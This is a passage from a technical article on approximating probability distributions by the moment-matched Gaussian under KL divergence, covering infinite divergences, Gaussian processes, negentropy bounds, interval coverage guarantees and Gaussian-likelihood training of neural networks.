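*A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows* (2026) gives a short proof. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential. Applying this to $\varphi-\log(p/q)$ under $p$ gives

$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\varphi}\,\frac{q}{p}\right]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_q[e^{\varphi}],$$

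and taking logarithms gives the inequality.

Now let $q=N(m,s^2)$ and $\varphi(x)=c\,(x-m)^2$. The average of $e^{\varphi}$ under $q$ is $1/\sqrt{1-2cs^2}$, which is finite as long as $c$ is below $1/(2s^2)$. Choosing $c=1/(4s^2)$ makes it $\sqrt2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(x-m)^2\big]\ \le\ 4s^2\left(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\tfrac12\log2\right).$$

So if $p$ has a finite divergence to at least one Gaussian, then $p$ has a finite variance. (A strict proof applies the inequality to $\varphi$ capped at a large value, then lets the cap go to infinity.) For the exponential distribution with mean 1 and $q=N(1,1)$, the bound on the variance is 3.06 and the true variance is 1. The same argument works in $d$ dimensions, with the squared distance measured in units of $q$'s covariance and $\tfrac d2\log2$ in place of $\tfrac12\log2$.

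The Student t distribution is an example of the divergence growing with the variance. It is bell-shaped, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy its tails are. With 1 degree of freedom it is the Cauchy distribution.

| Degrees of freedom | Variance | KL divergence to the closest Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 1.01 |
| 2.01 | 201 | 2.11 |
| 2 or fewer | Infinite or undefined | Infinite for every Gaussian |

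Half of all outcomes from a standard Student-t distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom lie within 0.82 of the centre, but the matched Gaussian has a standard deviation of 14.

An infinite variance is easy to miss because every finite sample has a finite variance. For Cauchy data, the sample variance tends to grow in proportion to the sample size, so fitting a Gaussian to ten times as much data typically makes the error bars about three times as wide.

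A best Gaussian approximation to the Cauchy distribution does exist under reverse KL, because the Gaussian average of the Cauchy's log density is finite. Among Gaussians centred on the peak, the best one has a standard deviation of about 1.63, and its 90% interval covers about 77% of Cauchy outcomes.

The exponential distribution shows the opposite behavior. Its forward divergence to $N(1,1)$ is finite, but its reverse divergence is infinite for every Gaussian, because every Gaussian puts some probability on negative numbers, where the exponential density is zero. Heavy tails in $p$ can make the forward divergence infinite, but regions where $p$ is zero contribute nothing to it.

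Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, use this tolerance to compute the probability that a Gaussian vector lands in a given region. They set the vector's density to zero outside the region and look for the closest Gaussian, without requiring either function to have a total area of one. The best fit then matches the total area as well as the mean and covariance, and that area is the required probability.

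### Data sets and other distributions without a density

The empirical distribution of a data set gives probability $1/n$ to each of its $n$ points, but a Gaussian gives all those points together probability zero. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober et al., 2020) states the general definition of KL divergence, under which $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is infinite whenever $q$ gives zero probability to an event that has positive probability under $p$. The KL divergence is therefore infinite when $p$ is the empirical distribution of any data set and $q$ is any Gaussian.

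The average log loss is still finite. It equals the expansion from the previous section without the entropy term, and minimising it does not require $p$ to have a density. As long as the covariance of the data is positive definite, the best Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the data, and the average log loss of any other Gaussian $q$ is higher by $\mathrm{KL}(N_p\,\|\,q)$.

This is why maximum likelihood returns the sample mean and covariance. It picks the parameters that give the observed data the highest density, which is the same as minimising the average log loss. For the points 1, 2 and 6, it gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.67. Many textbooks divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ to remove bias, which gives a variance of 7 and a slightly higher average loss on these points, 2.23 instead of 2.19.

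We can see where the infinity comes from by replacing each of the three points with a narrow uniform block of width $w$. The distribution then has a density, and its entropy is $\log 3w$. The closest Gaussian barely changes, since its variance rises by only $w^2/12$. The divergence is 5.70 nats at $w=0.01$ and 10.30 at $w=0.0001$. It grows without limit as the blocks shrink because the entropy falls without limit, and this growth is the same for every Gaussian.

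### Outcomes with no spread in some direction

When the covariance is singular, no Gaussian with a density minimizes the log loss. Suppose every outcome equals 5. The loss of $N(5,s^2)$ is −1.38 for $s=0.1$, −3.69 for $s=0.01$ and −5.99 for $s=0.001$. Narrowing the Gaussian always lowers the loss, and the limit, a point mass at 5, has no density.

In several dimensions, the loss can decrease without bound if the data have no spread in at least one direction. For example, if two outputs always add up to 100, they lie on a line, and a Gaussian centered on that line can become arbitrarily thin across it. The loss term $\log\det S$, where $S$ is the Gaussian's covariance, then goes to $-\infty$, while the other terms stay bounded because the data never deviate from the mean in that direction.

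The sample covariance of $n$ points has at most $n-1$ directions with any spread, so a full covariance matrix for ten outputs is singular with fewer than 11 observations. A neural network trained on only one outcome per input has a similar problem, which is one reason its predicted variance can collapse during training.

If the relationship between the outputs is exact and known, one can drop the redundant output and apply the theorem to the rest. Otherwise, the usual remedy is to add a little independent Gaussian noise to the outcomes. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ changes the covariance to $\Sigma+\sigma^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so no direction has a variance below $\sigma^2$. The noisy distribution also has a density, which can't exceed $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2}$, so its entropy can't be $-\infty$. Noise therefore makes every condition hold except finite second moments; for example,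 a Cauchy variable plus Gaussian noise still has an infinite variance.

### Random functions

Some models predict a whole curve, like the temperature at every moment of tomorrow. A stochastic process describes such a prediction by assigning a random value to every input. A Gaussian process is a stochastic process whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean function and covariance function, or kernel, specify it completely. The moment-matched Gaussian process has the same mean and covariance functions as the original process.

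The proof for vectors used densities, which don't exist here. As *On Sparse variational methods and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between stochastic processes* (2015) explains, densities need a notion of volume, and in infinitely many dimensions the only volume that is unchanged by shifts and finite on small regions is zero everywhere. Burt and colleagues instead use Shengyang Sun and colleagues' theorem that the divergence between two processes is the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the divergence between their values at those inputs. Adding inputs to a set never lowers the divergence, because extra observations can't make two processes harder to tell apart.

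Bruinsma and colleagues use this to extend the theorem. They assume that the values of $p$ at every finite set of inputs have a density and a positive-definite covariance, and that some Gaussian process with positive-definite covariances has a finite divergence from $p$. The moment-matched Gaussian process then uniquely minimises the divergence among Gaussian processes with positive-definite covariances.

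The proof applies the earlier identity to finite sets of inputs and passes to the limit. Let $q$ be a Gaussian process with finite divergence from $p$. On each finite set, the moment-matched Gaussian is at least as close to $p$ as $q$ is. Taking the supremum over finite sets shows that the matched process's divergence from $p$ is no larger than $q$'s, so it is also finite. The identity's three divergences can only increase as inputs are added, so the identity also holds in the limit. Therefore $q$ is as close to $p$ as the matched process only if the two are the same.

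### A 10% error in variance can be infinitely bad

The assumption that some Gaussian process has a finite divergence is much stronger than its counterpart for vectors. Bruinsma and colleagues give an example in which the true process is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and the smooth kernel

$$k(t,t')=\exp\left(-\tfrac12(t-t')^2\right).$$

The candidates have the same kernel multiplied by a factor $\sigma^2$. At $n$ distinct inputs, the formula for two Gaussians gives

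$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac n2\left(\frac1{\sigma^2}-1+\log\sigma^2\right).$$

The kernel's shape cancels out. For $\sigma^2=1.1$, each input adds 0.0022 nats, so 1,000 inputs give 2.2 nats and a million give 2,200. A best Gaussian process exists here, but the supremum is infinite for every factor except 1, so starting from a wrong factor and improving it step by step can't find it.

The divergence is infinite because observing a complete curve without error would reveal the factor exactly. One can estimate it by taking the values at $n$ inputs, rescaling them to remove the correlations that $k$ predicts, and averaging their squares. This average gets closer to the true factor as $n$ grows, so the two processes produce entirely different sets of curves. By the Feldman-Hájek theorem, which *Entropic regularization of Wasserstein distance between infinite-dimensional Gaussian measures and Gaussian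 processes* (2020) reviews, two Gaussian distributions over functions either agree on which events have zero probability or are concentrated on completely separate sets. Two Gaussian distributions over vectors always agree on these events if their covariances are positive definite.

KL divergences between models that people use are often infinite. Burt and colleagues prove that, under a mild smoothness condition, the divergence between a Gaussian process with positive-definite covariances and a model with finitely many parameters is infinite in both orders. Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution on their weights, are one class of finite-parameter models. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) derives a version of this result from the Feldman-Hájek theorem. A linearised network can vary in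 only as many directions as it has parameters, whereas the Gaussian process varies in infinitely many.

Burt and colleagues add that parametric models can still approximate Gaussian processes well, so an infinite divergence between processes is a poor guide to predictions at the inputs a user cares about.

For reverse KL, *Kullback-Leibler Approximation for Probability Measures on Infinite Dimensional Spaces* (Pinski, Simpson and colleagues, 2013) considers only targets that have a density relative to a fixed reference Gaussian. Any best Gaussian must then agree with the reference on which events have zero probability. A best Gaussian exists if at least one Gaussian has finite reverse KL divergence, but it may not be unique, as in finite dimensions.

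### Averaging over finite sets of inputs

Bruinsma and colleagues avoid the supremum by finding the best Gaussian at each finite set of inputs separately. This requires only that the divergence at each set be finite, which holds whenever the values there have finite entropy. Dropping an input from one of these matched Gaussians gives the matched Gaussian for the remaining inputs, so together they define a single process, the moment-matched one. If the original problem has a solution, it is this process.

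Second, they turn these separate problems into one objective that a computer can minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_X\,\|\,q_X)\big],$$

where $X$ is a random set of $n$ inputs and $p_X$ and $q_X$ are the distributions of the values there. Any fixed size of at least two is enough, because means and pairwise covariances determine a Gaussian process. The sampling has to reach every region of inputs. In the scaled-kernel example with pairs of inputs, the objective for $\sigma^2=1.1$ is 0.0044 nats, and it falls smoothly to zero as the factor approaches 1.

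The objective can be infinite even after averaging over randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Suppose the true process has the kernel $e^{-|t-t'|}$, which produces jagged curves, and the candidate has the smooth kernel $k$. The candidate predicts that values at nearby inputs are almost identical, but under the true process they typically differ by much more. At inputs 0.01 apart, the divergence is 96 nats. It grows roughly as one over the distance between the inputs, which is fast enough to make the average infinite.

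Bruinsma and colleagues therefore assume that both processes include independent observation noise with a variance of at least $\sigma^2$. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the size they add to their own data, the divergence at a distance of 0.01 falls from 96 nats to 1.15. If $M$ bounds the mean and covariance functions of both processes, they show that the divergence at any $n$ inputs is at most

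$$\frac{4n^2\max(M,1)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The bound is loose (160,000 nats for $n=10$, $M=1$ and $\sigma=0.05$), but it is finite, and under these assumptions the moment-matched Gaussian process is the unique minimiser of the average. The researchers then also average over the data sets on which the predictions depend. Up to a constant, this gives the usual maximum-likelihood objective for conditional neural processes, which are networks that turn a data set directly into predictions.

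Replacing the supremum with an average does not change the answer for forward KL, because the same process is best at every set of inputs. It can change the answer in methods that trade a KL penalty off against fit to the data. Burt and colleagues tested several such methods, which use reverse KL, on linear regression problems where they could compute the exact answer. All the methods that averaged over finite sets of inputs overfitted to some degree, as one would expect when averaging makes the penalty too small.

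The noise also makes the variance ambiguous, because a prediction's total variance combines observation noise with uncertainty about the underlying function, and only the second shrinks with more data. Bruinsma (2022), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, proves that the objective recovers both parts correctly if the candidates include the true predictions and produce only continuous functions, and if the sets of inputs can be arbitrarily large. If the functions may be discontinuous, a candidate can include some of the noise in its uncertainty about the function, and the minimiser is no longer unique.

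The approximation can be poor even when all these conditions hold. Bruinsma's thesis describes a process that is equally likely to be either of two fixed functions, $h_0$ and $h_1$. The moment-matched Gaussian process draws random blends $w\,h_1+(1-w)\,h_0$, where $w \sim N(0.5,\,0.25)$. About 81% of its draws have $w$ more than 0.1 away from both 0 and 1, so they resemble neither function. Neural processes reduce this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian after seeing each data set. Once a few observations have shown which function is the real one, the remaining uncertainty has a single peak.

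## How much does the best Gaussian lose, and which probabilities does it get wrong?

The best Gaussian approximation to $p$ is $N_p$, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The remaining divergence is the negentropy, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N_p)=h(N_p)-h(p)$. Shifts and invertible linear maps, such as changes of units, leave it unchanged, but nonlinear transformations can lower it. For example, exponential waiting times with mean 1 have a negentropy of 0.42 nats, but their logarithms have only 0.09 nats.

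With a loss of 0.42 nats, the true density at the outcome is about 1.5 times the Gaussian density, on a geometric average. A user can't infer from this loss whether the Gaussian's 95% interval contains 95% of outcomes.

### How large the loss can be

A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, one that never curves upwards. Gaussian, uniform and exponential densities are all log-concave. A log-concave density has a single peak, and its tails fall off at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution. Melbourne, Nayar and Roberto (2023), in *Minimum Entropy of a Log-Concave Variable with Fixed Variance*, proved that every log-concave density on the line with variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies

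$$h(p)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\sigma^2+1 .$$

The matched Gaussian has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so the negentropy is at most

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)-1=\tfrac12\log\frac{2\pi}{e}\approx0.419\ \text{nats}.$$

The exponential distribution reaches this limit exactly. The best earlier bound on the entropy allowed a loss of up to 0.73 nats.

The proof first shows that the worst case is a decreasing density. For each height, Melbourne and colleagues take the interval where the density exceeds that height and slide it along until it starts at zero. The resulting density only decreases. It takes each value over the same total length as before, so its entropy is unchanged, and they show that its variance is at least as large. Since entropy is concave and there are only three constraints (total probability, mean and variance), the logarithm of a worst-case density consists of at most two straight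 pieces. That leaves an inequality in three variables, which they prove directly.

The limit is lower for symmetric densities. *Sharp Moment-Entropy Inequalities and Capacity Bounds for Symmetric Log-Concave Distributions* (Madiman, Nayar and Tkocz, 2018) shows that a symmetric log-concave density loses at most $\tfrac12\log(\pi e/6)\approx0.18$ nats, and that only the uniform distribution loses that much. The loss is 0.07 nats for a two-sided exponential and 0.014 for the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian.

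Without an assumption like log-concavity, the loss has no upper limit. Melbourne and colleagues give the example of a uniform density on the two intervals $[-1-\varepsilon, -1]$ and $[1, 1+\varepsilon]$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the variance approaches 1 while the entropy, $\log(2\varepsilon)$, falls without limit. The loss is 3.08 nats at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 5.34 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 7.63 at $\varepsilon=0.001$.

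The loss can also be arbitrarily large for a distribution with a single peak. For the bell-shaped Student t distribution, it grows without limit as the degrees of freedom fall towards 2.

For a log-concave density over $n$ outputs, the loss is at most $0.419\,n$ nats, and $n$ independent exponential outputs reach that limit. When Madiman and colleagues wrote, the best known bound on the loss per output grew with the logarithm of $n$. Removing that growth was equivalent to solving Bourgain's slicing problem, which asks whether every convex body of volume one, in any number of dimensions, has a flat slice of at least some fixed size. Klartag and Lehec solved it, and OpenAI proved the sharp bound of 0.419 in October 2026. *A Simple Proof of the Slicing Theorem via Gaussian Transport* (Kipp and Milman, 2026) then gave a much shorter proof that the loss per output is bounded. Its limit is 0.70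 nats per output for log-concave densities in general, which is weaker than OpenAI's, and 0.35 for those symmetric about their centre, which is tighter. Mathematicians conjecture that the best constant for the symmetric case is 0.18, as in one dimension.

The total can still be large. A Gaussian fitted to 100 independent exponential outputs loses 42 nats.

### Intervals at 50%, 95% and 99.9%

Suppose a model reports the exact mean and variance of the outcome, and a user builds Gaussian intervals from them by taking the mean plus or minus 0.674, 1.960 and 3.291 standard deviations. The table gives the share of outcomes that fall inside each interval.

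| True distribution | Loss (nats) | 50% interval | 95% interval | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.18 | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.19 | 67% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 53% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Equal mixture of $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$ | 0.46 | 19% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| Two slabs, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 5.34 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Take the exponential row. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the probability of an outcome between $a$ and $b$ is $e^{-a}-e^{-b}$ when both are positive. The 50% interval runs from 0.326 to 1.674, so it covers

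$$e^{-0.326}-e^{-1.674}=0.722-0.187=0.535 .$$

The 95% interval runs from −0.960 to 2.960. No outcome is negative, so the interval covers $1-e^{-2.960}=0.948$. The 99.9% interval ends at 4.291 and covers $1-e^{-4.291}=0.986$.

The 95% intervals for the exponential and Student t distributions look almost exactly right, but the intervals at other levels do not. The 99.9% interval should miss one outcome in a thousand, but it misses about 14 for the exponential distribution and 11 for the Student t. The 50% interval for the Student t covers two thirds of the outcomes, so it is much too wide.

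These errors are linked because the variance is fixed. Rare extreme outcomes account for much of it, so the remaining outcomes must lie closer to the mean than a Gaussian's would. For the Student t distribution, the 1.1% of outcomes beyond the Gaussian's 99.9% interval account for 36% of the variance. Narrow intervals therefore cover too many outcomes and wide ones too few. Coverage equals the stated level at about 96.4% for the Student t and 94.7% for the exponential distribution, so checking only the 95% interval tests both Gaussians near the level where their coverage is correct.

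For flat and two-peaked distributions, the Gaussian's errors are reversed. These distributions have few outcomes near the mean and few or none far from it, so the Gaussian's central interval covers too little and its outer intervals cover too much. The best Gaussian loses almost the same number of nats on the uniform and Student t distributions, but its 50% interval covers too little of the uniform and too much of the Student t.

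The size of the loss is also a poor guide to how wrong the intervals are. Thinning the slabs from $\varepsilon=0.1$ to $\varepsilon=0.001$ adds 4.6 nats to the loss, but the three intervals still cover exactly the same shares of the probability.

When the true distribution is exponential, all the outcomes outside the Gaussian's 95% interval lie above it. The Gaussian puts 2.5% of outcomes above 2.96 and 2.5% below −0.96, but the true shares are 5.2% and zero. Waits longer than 2.96 therefore occur about twice as often as forecast, even though the interval's total coverage is within 0.2 percentage points of the stated level.

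A test based only on central intervals can't detect this. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) tested a year of Gaussian forecasts of daily maximum temperature. The forecasts passed a test of whether their central intervals were wide enough, but a test on the PIT values, which also record the side on which each outcome fell, rejected them with a p-value of 0.001 because their means were slightly biased. Valentin considers both results legitimate. An engineer worried about overconfidence may not mind a small bias if the intervals are wide enough to allow for it, but the total coverage would mislead someone exposed to errors in only one direction.

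### What the mean and variance guarantee

The table covers five known distributions, but in practice the shape is usually unknown. A user may then want to know how bad the coverage could be when only the mean and variance are right.

For any distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality limits how often outcomes fall outside an interval of the moment-matched Gaussian. Let $Z$ be the outcome's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that the average of $Z^2$ is 1. Whenever $|Z|\ge v$, $Z^2/v^2$ is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. The probability that $|Z|\ge v$ is therefore at most the average of $Z^2/v^2$, which is $1/v^2$. For a 95% Gaussian interval, $v=1.96$ and the bound is about 26%, so the interval covers at least about 74% of outcomes.

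This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a distribution with about 74% of its probability at the mean and 13% just beyond each end of the interval can come arbitrarily close to it.

Such a distribution has three separate peaks. If there is only one, the Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality multiplies the bound by $4/9$ for any $v$ above about 1.63, so the 95% interval covers at least 88% of outcomes. The factor is easiest to derive when the peak is at the mean. One can build any one-peaked distribution by mixing uniform distributions that each start at the peak and end at some distance $c$ from it. Such a uniform piece contributes $c^2/3$ to the average of $Z^2$, and a fraction $1-v/c$ of it lies beyond $v$. The ratio of the fraction to the contribution is

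$$\frac{3(1-v/c)}{c^2},$$

which is largest at $c=3v/2$, where it equals $4/(9v^2)$. Since the average of $Z^2$ is 1, no mixture can put more than $4/(9v^2)$ of its probability beyond $v$. Gauss proved this case in 1823. Vysochanskij and Petunin showed that the same bound holds when the peak is away from the mean.

The worst one-peaked distribution for a 95% interval has 65% of its probability exactly at the mean and the other 35% spread evenly within 2.94 standard deviations of it.

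*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) collects the best possible bounds of this kind, including one-sided bounds. The table applies its formulas to Gaussian intervals.

| What is known besides the mean and variance | 95% interval covers at least | Outcomes above the 95% interval, at most | 99.9% interval covers at least |
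|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 20.7% | 90.8% |
| Symmetric | 74% | 13.0% | 90.8% |
| One peak | 88% | 9.2% | 95.9% |
| Symmetric, one peak | 88% | 5.8% | 95.9% |
| Gaussian | 95% | 2.5% | 99.9% |

Assuming symmetry doesn't improve the two-sided guarantee, because the worst cases are already symmetric. It does improve the one-sided guarantee, because it rules out distributions whose misses all fall on that side. If only the mean and variance are known, the worst one-sided case has two possible outcomes. The first is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean and occurs about one time in five, and the second is about half a standard deviation below the mean. The Gaussian forecast gives a 2.5% chance of an outcome at least as high as the first.

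An interval must extend 4.47 standard deviations on each side of the mean to guarantee 95% coverage without any assumption about the distribution's shape. If the distribution has a single peak, 2.98 are enough. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, uses this single-peak bound to justify engineers' habit of treating three standard deviations as a safe margin.

Chebyshev's inequality also limits how often a model's intervals miss across many inputs, each with its own mean and variance, provided that the squared errors, each divided by the model's stated variance, average at most 1. This bound holds for the average over those inputs, and coverage at a particular input may be much lower.

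These are worst cases, and real distributions usually do better. The exponential's 95% interval covers 94.8% against a guaranteed 88%.

### Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee coverage

It would be convenient if the KL divergence limited how wrong an interval could be. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit for every event $A$:

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} ,$$

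where $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the probabilities of $A$ under $p$ and $q$. For the exponential distribution and its matched Gaussian, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.419/2}=0.46$. So the inequality guarantees only that the 95% interval covers at least 49% of outcomes. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees 74% without any knowledge of the divergence.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the error for every event, including the worst one, which is rarely an interval around the mean. For the exponential distribution, the event with the largest error is that the outcome is either negative or between 0.92 and 3.08. The Gaussian gives this event a probability of 67%, while its true probability is 35%. The error of 32 points is fairly close to the limit of 46, but few users would ask about that event.

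We can get a sharper bound by looking only at whether the outcome falls inside the interval. Grouping outcomes into "inside" and "outside" can't increase a KL divergence, so if the true coverage of a 95% interval is $c$, then

$$c\log\frac{c}{0.95}+(1-c)\log\frac{1-c}{0.05}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N_p).$$

With a divergence of 0.419 nats, this requires $c$ to be at least about 66%. That is still weaker than Chebyshev's bound.

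Pinsker's inequality guarantees coverage within one percentage point of the stated level only when the divergence is at most 0.0002 nats. The logistic distribution, with a loss of 0.014 nats, is about as close to Gaussian as one can hope for in practice, but the inequality allows an error of 8.5 points. The 95% interval from its matched Gaussian actually covers 94.4%.

Even an error of one percentage point is too much for extreme intervals. When a Gaussian is matched to a logistic distribution, its 99.9% interval covers only 99.5% of outcomes, so it misses five times as often as stated. Rare outcomes contribute little to the average log loss, so a Gaussian can misjudge their probability by a large factor while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence. A model developer might reasonably call a fit with a loss of 0.014 nats excellent, but it would not be good enough for someone who relies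 on the 99.9% interval for safety.

### What survives the replacement

Replacing $p$ by $N_p$ preserves the average of every function that is at most quadratic in the outcomes. This includes the mean and variance, but also several quantities that users often want:

- The expected squared error of any single-number forecast $a$ stays the same, because it equals $\sigma^2+(\mu-a)^2$.
- The variance of any weighted sum of outputs stays the same, because it depends only on the weights and the covariance matrix. The variance of a journey's total time, for example, follows from the variances and covariances of its legs.
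- The best linear prediction of one output from the others, together with its average squared error, stays the same for the same reason.

Using the Gaussian therefore loses nothing if the only goal is to minimise squared error. Most other quantities change. The table compares the exponential distribution with its matched Gaussian.

| Quantity | Exponential with mean 1 | $N(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
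| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Expected squared error of forecasting 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Expected absolute error of forecasting 1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.69 | 1 |
| Most likely value | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of a value above 5 | 0.67% | 0.003% |
| Probability of a negative value | 0% | 16% |

Medians and other quantiles change, and the probability of a value above 5 is wrong by a factor of about 200. A Gaussian also has only one peak and gives some probability to every interval, so it can't represent two separate clusters of outcomes or a hard limit such as zero. Cutting the Gaussian off at zero and rescaling the rest would remove the negative values but raise the mean from 1 to 1.29, so the mean would no longer match.

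With several outputs, the Gaussian also loses any dependence that the covariance doesn't capture. Suppose $x$ is a standard Gaussian and $y$ is $x^2$ plus a little noise. Their covariance is zero, because large positive and large negative values of $x$ both go with a large $y$. The matched Gaussian therefore treats them as independent, and it still predicts a $y$ of about 1 when $x=3$, although $y$ is then close to 9.

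A Gaussian often fits a weighted sum of outputs better than it fits the individual outputs, because a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian whatever their shapes. Ten independent exponential waiting times have a joint loss of 4.19 nats, but their total has a loss of only 0.034 nats. The Gaussian's tail is still too thin for the total. Its 99.9% interval covers 99.6%, so it misses about four times as often as it should.

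### A test on a tracking filter

Tracking systems often make this replacement to save memory and computation. Valentin tested its effect on coverage with a simulated robot that moved at random among beacons at known positions, with a small steady drift. The robot took noisy measurements of its distance to the beacons, and a particle filter used them to estimate its position. The filter kept 500 weighted guesses and updated their weights and positions with every measurement. Its motion model left out the drift, so its predictions were slightly wrong even before any replacement.

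Valentin then replaced the cloud at each step with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and checked how often the true position fell inside the Gaussian's elliptical prediction regions. At the 50% level, the Gaussian regions contained the true position 46% of the time, compared with 49% for the particles. Valentin attributes the difference to the lost shape of the cloud, which may have had more than one cluster because of the drift. The lower coverage fits the table above, where flat and two-peaked distributions have low coverage at the centre. A cloud with one sharp peak and long tails would have raised the 50% coverage instead.

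The evidence for an effect is weak. Both coverage curves stayed within the range that a calibrated forecaster would produce 95% of the time. Both versions also passed a simple test for overconfidence, which checks several coverage levels and corrects for the multiple comparisons. Only a more sensitive test, on PIT values computed from the Gaussian's ellipses, rejected the Gaussian, with a p-value of 0.046. That test assumes independent observations, but these were consecutive positions of one robot, and Valentin notes elsewhere in the paper that they violate the assumption.

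The comparison also changed both the distribution and the way coverage was measured. For the particles, Valentin projected the cloud and the true position onto a line in a random direction and checked whether an interval on that line contained the projected position. For the Gaussian, the regions were ellipses. The two methods can respond differently to the same error, such as a filter that lags behind the robot in one direction. Projecting the Gaussian onto the same random lines would show how much of the three-point gap comes from replacing the particles with a Gaussian.

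## What does a neural network trained with a Gaussian likelihood learn?

The previous section measured what a Gaussian loses even when its mean and variance are exactly right. A regression network has to learn those two numbers from examples, and it usually sees only one outcome $y$ for each input $x$. In the standard design, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input. Training lowers the average Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the observed outcomes:

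$$\mathrm{NLL}=\tfrac12\log 2\pi\sigma^2(x)+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} .$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs that minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood are the true mean and variance of $y$ at each $x$, whether or not the noise is Gaussian.

### The loss as a KL divergence

At one fixed input, the expected NLL is the average log loss of the forecast $N(\mu(x),\sigma^2(x))$ when outcomes come from $p(y|x)$. That is the entropy of $p(y|x)$ plus a forward KL divergence. Averaging over inputs gives

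$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p(y|x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,N(\mu(x),\sigma^2(x))\big)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the expected NLL is the same as minimising the average KL divergence. If the network can choose its outputs separately at each input, it minimises this average by predicting the moment-matched Gaussian at every input. Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove this for vectors of outputs and full covariance matrices in *The Degeneracy Distillery*.

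For example, suppose waiting times are exponential with a mean $m(x)$ that depends on the time of day. The best network outputs the correct mean $m(x)$ and variance $m(x)^2$. Its expected NLL is the average of $1.42+\log m(x)$, compared with $1+\log m(x)$ for a forecaster who reports the exponential distribution. Training cannot remove the difference of 0.42 nats, which is the negentropy of the exponential distribution.

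The result applies only to inputs that the training data cover. The loss does not constrain the outputs for other inputs, so a network can predict a small variance for an input unlike any in the training data.

### When the network cannot fit every input

A simple model may be unable to give each input its own mean and variance. *Moment-Matching Conditions for Exponential Families with Conditioning or Hidden Data* (Domke, 2020) shows that a conditional exponential family then matches moments only on average. At the maximum-likelihood fit, each sufficient statistic has the same average in the data as under the model's predictions at the same inputs. For a straight-line fit with one constant variance, the statistics are $y$, $xy$ and $y^2$. Matching them makes the errors average zero, leaves them uncorrelated with $x$, and sets the variance to the mean squared error.

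Suppose the mean is right everywhere, but the noise variance is 1 for half the inputs and 9 for the other half. A single variance fitted to all the inputs is 5. If the noise is Gaussian, the model's 90% intervals cover 99.98% of outcomes in the low-noise half and 78% in the high-noise half. Overall coverage is 89%, so checking it alone would show almost nothing wrong.

A weaker version of moment matching holds for any network that can multiply all its variances by a constant. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to that constant is zero, so the squared errors divided by the predicted variances average exactly 1. When this condition holds, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that 95% intervals have average coverage of at least 74%. But training enforces the condition only on the training data.

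### A perfect loss does not certify the shape

A loss, or scoring rule, is proper if reporting the true distribution minimises its expected value (Section 2). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it strictly proper if no other report achieves that minimum. They also restate a theorem that, in regression, minimising the average loss identifies the true conditional distribution at almost every input if and only if the loss is strictly proper.

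The log loss is strictly proper when the forecaster may report any density. The Gaussian NLL, however, uses only the mean and variance of the forecast. Without its constant and its factor of one half, it is the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which applies to any forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that this score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives its expected value, which depends on the true distribution only through its mean and variance. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) lists the excess over the best possible score, which is twice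 the KL divergence between the Gaussians with the same means and variances as the true distribution and the forecast.

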